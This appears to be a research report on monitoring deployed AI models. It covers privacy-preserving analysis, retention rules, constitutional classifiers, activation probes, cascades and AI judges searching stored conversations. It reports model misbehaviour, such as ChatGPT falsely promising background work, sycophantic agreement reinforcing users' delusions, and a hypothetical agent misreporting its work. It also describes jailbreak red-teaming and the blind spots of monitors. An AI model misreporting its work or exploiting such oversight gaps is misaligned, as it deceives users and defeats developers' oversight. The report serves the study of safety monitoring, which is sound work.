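Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack on Urania with very weak privacy settings. The cautious attacker's answers on the Claude version were right 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% of the time at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so for someone with ten conversations in the data, the ε that covers all of them is ten times as large.

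Google has since used Urania on real prompts for making and editing images, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Viral trends suit the method because, by definition, they involve many people. Researchers are still looking for better trade-offs, and *SHIP* (2026) compares differentially private methods, including an improved version of Urania.

A developer can apply the guarantee to only part of its work. Liu and colleagues apply it only to the published summaries. Inside the company, a detector can still examine each conversation, and a few authorized people can read what it flags. Anthropic's safety runs work roughly this way, without the aggregation threshold. Users then have to trust the company's access controls. Those controls can also hinder investigation, as in 2025, when privacy rules limited what Anthropic's engineers could see of the faults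 in Claude.

### Traffic that developers cannot analyze

A detector also needs conversations to examine, but developers exclude or never receive much of the traffic. They store some of this traffic but leave it out of research. Tamkin and colleagues excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers from their study of Claude use. The outside studies of 2026 did the same, and they included conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

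Under zero data retention, an arrangement for business customers, the developer stores neither prompts nor responses once it has answered a request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists exceptions for flagged content and legal holds. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that eligible API customers can use this arrangement and that the existing safety checks compatible with it judge each interaction separately. Such a check can catch a harmful response as it happens, but if the developer learns of a new fault later, it has no old conversations to search, so it cannot work out when the fault began or how often it occurred. Even without zero retention, qualifying business customers can choose how long OpenAI keeps their data, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

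Customers can also use a model through another company's cloud. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting for Amazon Bedrock, which runs models from many developers, under which AWS neither stores requests nor shares them with the model's developer. Developers see the least of how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

| Provider | Traffic | What the developer can analyze later |
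|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users who opt out of model improvement, Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, API | Left out of most of its 2026 deployment-simulation experiments; other checks may cover it |
| OpenAI | API customers with zero retention | No stored prompts or responses |
| Anthropic | Claude Code consumers who have not opted in | Left out of the 2026 outside studies |
| Anthropic | Team, Enterprise and API customers | Left out of published Clio research; safety runs can include some API traffic |
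| Anthropic | API requests to all but its most capable models | No stored conversation content by default |
| Anthropic | API requests to its most capable models | 30 days of prompts and responses, with exceptions |
| Amazon Bedrock | Requests with retention switched off | Nothing from AWS |
| Developers of open-weight models | Downloaded copies | Nothing, unless users report it |

### Retention rules for the most capable models

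In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models. *Covered Models* lists the models for which Anthropic requires at least 30 days of data storage. The first two were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by November there were six, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rule also applies on other companies' clouds, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the stored data stays with the cloud company.

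Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the retention rule by citing attacks that are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

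OpenAI chose to keep zero retention. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions while the data stays on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal and never sees the prompts or responses, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The article also quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt the business if competitors did not follow.

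Two weeks later Anthropic introduced its own compromise, a set of safeguards that it considers equivalent to zero retention for privacy (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of the data and send any flags to the customer's staff for review. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention, an exception missing from the June version of Anthropic's rule. On Amazon's cloud, the exception covers internal use through December 31, 2026, according to AWS. Real-time classifiers still run on this traffic.

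Storing data for 30 days helps most with patterns that form within a month. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million behavior took 62.5 days on average to produce the five flagged cases that reviewers needed. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for longer, so reviewers would still have all five. But the unflagged conversations from the first month would have been deleted, so no one could measure how common the behavior was when it began.

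Leaving the review to customers can also hide a pattern that spans companies. Suppose an agent misreports its work once at each of 50 companies. The automated systems might not flag this, since Anthropic describes them as looking for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials. If they did flag it, each company's staff would see one odd case and might dismiss it. Unless Anthropic also received a count of the flags, nobody would be able to see that there were 50.

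## Classifiers that check each exchange

A classifier that runs while the model is answering can cover traffic that the developer never stores. It can check every exchange instead of a sample, and it can stop a harmful reply without any person reading it. However, it screens only for the categories its developers chose beforehand.

### Before, during and after the reply

A classifier can check the user's prompt, the reply as the model generates it, or the finished exchange. Checking the prompt works well for detecting misuse, because a harmful request is often recognizable before the model replies. It cannot reveal most model failures, such as a fabricated answer to an ordinary question.

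Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The company trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The reply classifier did not have the prompt, so it could miss harmful replies that look harmless without it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt alone, then checks each small batch of tokens in the reply, as it is generated, together with the conversation so far. A flag blocks the rest of the reply.

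Checking a reply during generation creates extra chances for false alarms, since one high score anywhere in a long reply is enough to block it. In their later detectors, which need less computation, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of 16 neighboring tokens during training, so that a single odd word matters less. Each training label describes a whole exchange, but the opening of a harmful reply is often innocuous. The researchers therefore give more weight to the tokens that the detector scores as most harmful, so that it can learn that an opening is harmless even if the rest of the reply is not.

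A classifier that runs after an exchange has finished is too late to prevent harm from that exchange. But no one is waiting for its result, so the developer can use a slower model or combine evidence from many replies.

### Choosing a threshold

A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer sets the threshold above which an exchange is flagged. Lowering this threshold raises recall but also flags more harmless exchanges. In most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues started from a rate of flags they could tolerate, setting the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, and then measured how well it resisted attacks.

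In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied detectors for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds using a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. If a lower threshold flags one more percentage point of ordinary prompts, it has to catch ten more percentage points of attacks to be worthwhile.

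Although the formula gives false alarms the larger weight, it penalizes each missed attack far more, because the weights apply to rates and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is an attack. Among ten million prompts, one percentage point of the ordinary ones is about 100,000 prompts, while ten percentage points of the attacks is ten. The formula treats these as equally bad, so one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms.

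### Why a cheap filter comes first

Running a capable classifier on everything is expensive. A cascade reduces the cost by having a cheap filter score every exchange and pass only the doubtful ones to a larger model. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the filter, c₂ is the cost of the larger model, and f is the share of exchanges that the filter passes on.

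Suppose the filter uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the larger model uses 3, and the filter passes on 10% of exchanges. The average is then 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for using the larger model on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade with roughly these proportions and report that the filter accounted for about 77% of its compute, which agrees with 1/1.3. Most of any further reduction therefore had to come from a filter that used less compute.

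The filter can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it sends the exchanges it flags to the larger model instead of refusing them. If the filter passes on 10% of harmless exchanges and the larger model flags 1% of those, the cascade flags only 0.1% of harmless exchanges. But the larger model never checks cases the filter misses. If the filter catches 95% of real cases and the larger model flags 90% of those, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. Developers therefore set the filter's threshold low so that it misses few real cases.

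Using an activation probe as the filter adds almost no computation. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The language model has already computed the activations, so only the probe's own calculation is extra. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

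### Anthropic's figures from live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues' final system uses a linear probe as the filter. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The combination worked better than either detector alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes.

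The researchers ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. It was a shadow deployment, which normally means a system scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If the probe itself uses no compute, the formula gives 0.055 × 3, or 0.165 units, about an eighth of the 1.3 units for the earlier cascade. That matches the reduction the researchers report.

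| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found in testing | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% for the 2025 system to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the older design in the table, and two of the intermediate systems refused fewer harmless queries than the final one.

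The vulnerabilities come from tests in which Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If discoveries occur at random, its 95% confidence interval extends to 0.028 per thousand queries, above the 0.019 measured for the oldest design.

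None of these figures measures recall on live traffic. The closest substitute is a test of the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack exercises, where about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The attacks were deliberate attempts to obtain weapons information, so the result is weak evidence of how well the probe detects less obvious harm from ordinary users.

The flag rate limits how precise the system can be. At 100 million responses a day, a rate of 0.05% means 50,000 flags. If one response in 100,000 were truly harmful, there would be 1,000 to find, so at most 2% of the flags could be correct, even with perfect recall. That precision may be acceptable for automatic blocking, since a false alarm withholds one answer from one user and no employee has to read the conversation. But 50,000 mostly false flags a day would be useless for alerting staff to a new problem without further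 sorting.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to classify because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers. The researchers compared several probe designs with language models prompted to classify the same text. The table gives their results for one language model, the new probe they selected for further study, and a standard linear probe.

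| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless short security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Selected new probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Standard linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |

The standard probe has a 99% miss rate because it averages its scores over the whole prompt, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Using a maximum risks false alarms, because a long prompt contains many harmless passages that might score highly. One rejected design missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers could also fix the problem by training a probe on long prompts,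 but training would cost 22 times as much.

A developer who tested the standard probe only on short prompts would have thought its recall was 86%. Recall measured on one kind of traffic can be almost meaningless for another, and a developer who cannot read the traffic may not notice when it changes.

Google's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, has two thresholds. The system clears a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide and overlap. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, passing on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as checking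 them all with Flash, so the cheaper cascade must pass on a smaller share of prompts or prompts that cost less to check.

The work informed the probes that Google has since put into public versions of Gemini. These results cover only prompts and come from prepared test sets, some of which include real user traffic with personal details removed. The researchers do not report a flag rate or recall for the probes in public use.

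### A classifier for the model's own conduct

The detectors described so far look mainly for misuse. Microsoft researchers built one for model behaviors that might harm a user psychologically. Their paper, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), defines eight such behaviors, including claiming to be conscious or to have a body, encouraging attachment, and presenting itself as better than human relationships. The detector does not look for the harm itself, which depends on the user's circumstances and may develop over many conversations.

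Their filter is a simple statistical model that scores an embedding of the reply. For each of the eight behaviors, it passes likely cases to an AI judge, and the cascade flags a reply only if both detectors agree. On held-out examples with human labels, the results were:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Reduction in judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 76% | 74% | 100% |
| AI judge alone | 80% | 78% | None |
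| Cascade | 86% | 76% | 73% |

Averaged over the eight behaviors, the cascade's recall was about two percentage points lower than the judge's, its precision was six points higher, and it needed 73% fewer judge calls. These figures come from roughly 190 artificial replies, labeled by one person. The researchers chose the replies to include plenty of positive cases, so precision would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where such cases are rare.

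On 10,066 replies from WildChat, the cascade cut judge calls by 97.1%. The reduction was larger because fewer replies looked suspicious. For rare behaviors, the share of replies that the filter passes on is close to its false-positive rate, so the reduction depends on the traffic as well as the detector. Even with a 97.1% reduction, a service with 100 million replies a day would need about 23 million judgments a day to cover all eight behaviors. The researchers' method calls the judge three times for each judgment.

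Akpinar and colleagues could not estimate recall on WildChat, because nobody had labeled it for these behaviors. The cascade flagged 1.5% of WildChat replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%, although the cascade should flag only replies that the judge also flags. Random variation between judge calls seems unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the WildChat rates are poor evidence of how common the behaviors are.

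The method has some privacy advantages. The filter needs only the model's reply, which usually contains less about the user than the prompt does. The researchers also suggest testing detectors on artificial and public conversations, so that staff do not have to routinely read flagged user conversations. They warn that a detector's probabilities may be wrong when the traffic differs from the test data. A developer that never checks live flags cannot easily tell whether this has happened.

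### What Anthropic's classifiers missed in 2024

Anthropic has used Clio to look for gaps in its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. For each cluster of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that the safety classifiers had flagged. A high rating with few flags suggested missed cases, and a low rating with many flags suggested false alarms.

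Across clusters, the correlation between concern ratings and flag rates was 0.71, so differences in the ratings account for roughly half the variation in flag rates (0.71 squared is about 0.5). The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material, which Anthropic's rules forbade.

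The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés are full of personal details, which also appear in attempts to track or target someone. They also wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and statistics for fighting monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. The developer can add harmless examples of these kinds to the training data.

Recall can't be calculated from the 31% of role-play conversations that were flagged, because nobody established how many of the role-play conversations were violations. Assuming every flag was right, recall was 62% if half of the conversations were violations and 34% if 90% were.

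The ratings used to judge the classifiers also came from a model. Tamkin and colleagues treated these ratings as correct after comparing them with human ratings of the 200 conversations they had used to test Clio's summaries. The rank correlation was 0.84, so the model and the reviewers mostly agreed on which conversations were worse. But Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged half of those conversations, which made this a weak test of whether the model recognizes harms that the tools miss. If the rating model and the classifiers both miss some kind of harm, comparing them will show perfect agreement about it.

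Averaging by cluster also hides rare cases. Suppose one conversation in a cluster of 1,000 is a serious violation, and the model rates it 5 and the harmless ones 1. The average would be 1.004 instead of 1, and nobody would investigate. The comparison can therefore show that a classifier is weak on a whole type of request, but not how often it misses isolated cases.

A miss did not always mean that a user obtained something harmful. Claude may have refused the request, and Anthropic had other classifiers that the comparison left out.

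### Categories that nobody has defined

A classifier's recall, however high, applies only to the categories in its training data. The constitution that Cunningham and colleagues used covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The resulting classifier runs on every exchange, but it was not trained to flag a model that invents a legal precedent or claims to have run a test it never ran.

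Gaps also occur within a category. Akpinar and colleagues left role-play out of their training data, then applied their detectors to real conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. The AI judge flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies for claiming a physical body, while the trained classifiers flagged far fewer. Most of the replies the judge flagged contained stage directions, such as the chatbot moving or touching the user. The classifiers may have missed real cases because they had not learned this style of writing, or the judge may have taken fiction literally. Without human labels, the researchers could not tell which.

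Adding a behavior takes preparation. For each one, Akpinar and colleagues wrote a definition with exceptions and examples, generated 1,000 test scenarios, collected replies from several models, labeled them and set a threshold. Once such a classifier is running, it can flag a new case within seconds, but a new kind of fault may go unflagged for months before anyone thinks to define it.

A classifier with 76% recall that runs on all traffic finds 76% of the occurrences of a behavior it was built to detect, compared with 0.08% in the earlier example of daily sampling. Its coverage of behaviors outside its categories is close to zero until someone notices the fault in another way.

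## AI judges that search past conversations

A developer that keeps conversations can later search them for things nobody was looking for when they took place. An AI judge makes this practical because it needs only a written description of what to look for, whereas a classifier needs training examples. The judge can read the whole conversation after it ends, including how the user reacted to each reply. Staff then see mostly counts and summaries.

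OpenAI and Anthropic have used AI judges to search stored conversations to estimate how many users are in distress, rate how much Claude replaces users' own judgment, and look for failures no one had listed. OpenAI also uses judges as graders in its forecasts of failure rates.

### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy and mood), of suicidal planning, or of emotional reliance on the model. It gives each estimate as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. The last column multiplies the user shares by the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, as The Decoder did.

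| What OpenAI counted | Weekly users | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding up the rows would overstate the total, since one person can show several kinds of sign. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

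OpenAI does not describe the detector behind these counts, except to say that it accepts some false positives in exchange for useful recall. It also warns that the estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve.

More than 170 clinicians supported the wider project by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising on the approach. When they judged whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. This is modest agreement, since two people guessing at random would agree half the time. OpenAI published no comparable figure for how often clinicians agree that a user shows signs of psychosis, which is the judgment the counts depend on.

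The counts are of users, many of whom would have been in distress even if they had never used ChatGPT, so they do not show how often the model failed. OpenAI reports only relative changes in the failure rate. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in both difficult mental health conversations and conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. A 65% cut would leave 3.5% of replies falling short if the starting rate were 10%, but 0.35% if it were 1%. OpenAI does not give the starting rate in live traffic, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

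OpenAI does publish absolute scores from tests. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, for example, its automated graders judged 92% of the new model's replies compliant, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. But the company chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October shares still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. News coverage in May, such as tportal's *OpenAI uvodi sustav upozorenja za mentalno zdravlje u ChatGPT-u*, still cited the October shares. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the public's ignorance on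 technology companies deliberately withholding such information.

OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, the model named in at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, cites two outside studies that found improvements in newer models. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. Both studies concern how models reply, so they can't be used to check the number of users in distress.

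### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgment

Anthropic's study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), measured something closer to a model failure. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could plausibly disempower the person.

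In one study, AI judges rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for reality distortion, value judgment distortion and action distortion. Reality distortion is mild when the model fails to correct a mistaken statistic, and severe when it confirms a user's belief in a government plot against them. The instructions exclude fiction and ordinary task failures, such as wrong calculations. Value judgment distortion is severe when a user systematically leaves moral questions to the model, and action distortion is severe when a user hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

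The researchers based the categories on their own reasoning and on clusters of conversation summaries. A model wrote the summaries, describing how conversations affected users' control over their own thinking. The conversations were ones that people had shared with Anthropic by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. To set where each level began, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated examples and a researcher rated them until the boundaries seemed clear. The scale therefore depends heavily on the opinions of a few people.

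The main sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. The analysis had four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones, along with those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining conversations in each category. If it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or done something they regretted.
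3. Opus summarized the relevant behavior of the user and the model.
4. Anthropic's Clio method grouped the summaries and produced descriptions for the researchers to read.

Anthropic's own summary of the study gives the rates as follows, with the mild and moderate figures taken from a chart:

| Category | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
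| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rate of severe reality distortion is 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day. The distortion came most often from flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and rarely from outright invention. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and social media activity as proof that someone was stalking the user.

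Moderate or severe cases were concentrated in a few subjects. They made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle according to the paper, or about 9.5% according to the chart in Anthropic's summary. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. An average over all traffic is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone asking for marriage advice.

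Opus flagged 0.048% of conversations for signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief and 0.018% for signs that the user had taken an action they regretted. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and later told Claude that it did not sound like them. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound, because a user who regrets something may never return to the same conversation to mention it. False alarms, however, would inflate the estimates.

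To look for a trend, the study used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the overall rise was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to either model. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. They may also have sent fewer complaints about simple mistakes as models improved, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of the sample.

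A change in subject matter does not explain the whole rise, since rates also rose within the highest-risk subjects. But users who give feedback are unusual, and their habits can change. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a change in the feedback than of Claude becoming more harmful to the average user.

### Correcting a count for false positives

A detector's observed rate combines the real cases it finds with its false alarms:

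observed rate = true prevalence × recall + (1 − true prevalence) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the true prevalence gives:

true prevalence = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Take the observed rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion and assume that the judge's recall is 80%. If it wrongly rates one other conversation in 2,000 as severe, the true prevalence is (0.00076 − 0.0005) / (0.8 − 0.0005), or about 0.033%. That is less than half the observed rate, although the judge is right about 99.95% of the conversations that are not severe. Other false-positive rates give very different answers:

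| False-positive rate | True prevalence | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.083% | 87% |
| 0.03% | 0.058% | 61% |
| 0.05% | 0.033% | 34% |
| 0.07% | 0.008% | 8% |

The false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.076%, because false alarms alone would then exceed the total number of flags. If recall is 80%, the true prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 0.095%.

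Anthropic's validation does little to narrow this range. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus matched the label exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. But even if all 50 conversations had been harmless and Opus had rated none of them severe, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 6% (the 95% confidence limit under the rule of three). Haiku passes only 7.35% of traffic to Opus, so the limit for the whole system would be about 0.44%, which is still nearly six times the observed rate.

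Agreement within one level is also a weak test of a severe rating, because it counts mistaking moderate for severe as a success. Moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe, so if the judge rated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, there would be about one false severe rating for every two truly severe conversations.

Recall is also uncertain. Among 5,000 conversations from the feedback data, Haiku discarded 11.7% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe in at least one category. That figure excludes cases that both models would miss.

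Sharma and colleagues used a handful of real examples to refine the judge's instructions for detecting signs of actual harm. They argue that a judge prone to false positives would have wrongly flagged many conversations while they searched for those examples. That rules out a high false-positive rate, but even a rate of 0.048%, which would look low in such a search, could account for every reported case of a user adopting a distorted belief.

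The cluster descriptions are better evidence that many of the flags are real, because they report specific, repeated conduct, such as Claude telling users that they were prophets. They also revealed a group of false alarms on a scale that rated whether users treated Claude as an authority over them. Among 539 conversations rated moderate or severe on that scale, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users ordering Claude to call them "Master". Clustering flagged conversations can reveal systematic errors like this one, but not isolated ones, without anyone reading the conversations.

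People could check the judge's accuracy by reading some of the flagged conversations. If reviewers read 200 of the 1,140 severe cases and found that 60% were correctly flagged, the true share among all 1,140 would probably be between 53% and 67%. This would be a small job, but these users had not agreed to let staff read their conversations, and no person read the raw text in the main sample. The researchers could have run the check on the feedback conversations, which users had chosen to share. However, the precision measured there would not apply directly to the main sample, because people rate unusual conversations more often.

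OpenAI's counts are also harder to interpret because each user sends many messages, and each message could trigger a false alarm. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the 0.01% with possible signs of psychosis or mania comes to about 1.75 million a week, or about three for each of the 560,000 people. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, which OpenAI does not state, the totals could mean that 500,000 people each had one message flagged by mistake and the other 60,000 sent about 21 flagged messages each. The detector would need to wrongly flag only about three messages in 100,000 for this to happen. OpenAI's detector may well be more accurate than that, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

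### Starting from the user's reaction

Both of those studies began by defining what to count, but a method from early 2026 starts with changes in the user's mood. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had OpenAI's reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset, frustrated or discouraged. The search used only conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The reasoning models then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might have caused the change, quoted their evidence and explained the problem. They then grouped the explanations into common themes.

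Several of the published examples would be hard to find with a classifier trained on a list of harms:

- A user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its center was. ChatGPT confidently described a different, weaker earthquake, relying on outdated sources, and kept insisting that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area.
- ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and said when it would finish. The user waited for hours before it admitted that it could not do the work.
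- A user asked for an Excel macro, a small program that automates a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows without suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone.

In the Excel case, the code was a reasonable reading of an unclear request, and the mistake became visible only when the user described the result. The user's reply therefore both drew attention to the conversation and showed what was wrong with the code. Reliable labels for live traffic are usually scarce, and users who explain what went wrong provide some without extra labeling work.

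Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Filtering for worsened moods therefore helps find violations, but the filter is weak. Suppose that moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Then 98% of the conversations with worsened moods contain no violation, and a search limited to them misses about 90% of all violations. Sheahan does not publish the underlying rates, so the real shares could be quite different.

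The comparison also depends on how OpenAI identified violations. A judge that can see a user getting angry may be more likely to notice a fault in the reply, or to count a debatable reply as a violation. Sheahan does not say whether the judges could see the user's reaction when they assessed ChatGPT's replies. If they could, some of the doubling could be due to the judges' bias.

To check the method, OpenAI compared the judges' findings for three models. The judges described GPT-5 as less colloquial than GPT-4o and less prone to untrue statements, and found that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These differences matched public comments, release notes and the company's internal tests. The check shows that judges can detect broad differences between models, but it does not show how rare a fault the method can find, because tone affects a large share of conversations.

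More capable models made better judges. Sheahan built a test from a mixture of real traffic and attempts by people to provoke bad behavior. Judges and experts both scored the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5's scores were closest to the experts', followed by those of OpenAI o3, an earlier reasoning model, and then the still older o1. The models ranked in the same order on F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Giving a judge more time to reason also helped, but less than using a better model.

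The test had a higher share of problem cases than ordinary traffic, so precision would be lower in live use. Sheahan concludes that o1, released about a year before the study, was not capable enough for this kind of audit. If so, later judges could find faults that earlier ones missed, provided the developer has kept the old conversations.

### Blameless replies and satisfied users

A user's mood can worsen for many reasons besides the model. People often consult a chatbot during a bad day, and writing about a problem can make it feel worse. The model may also upset a user by doing what it should. According to Anthropic, the Oxford group that studied Claude traffic in 2026 found early signs that users push back when Claude refuses or disagrees. A search for worsening moods would collect many justified refusals, and training a model to avoid the responses that preceded those moods could make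 it too compliant. Sheahan says that OpenAI uses mood only to choose conversations for closer inspection and does not train its models to improve users' moods.

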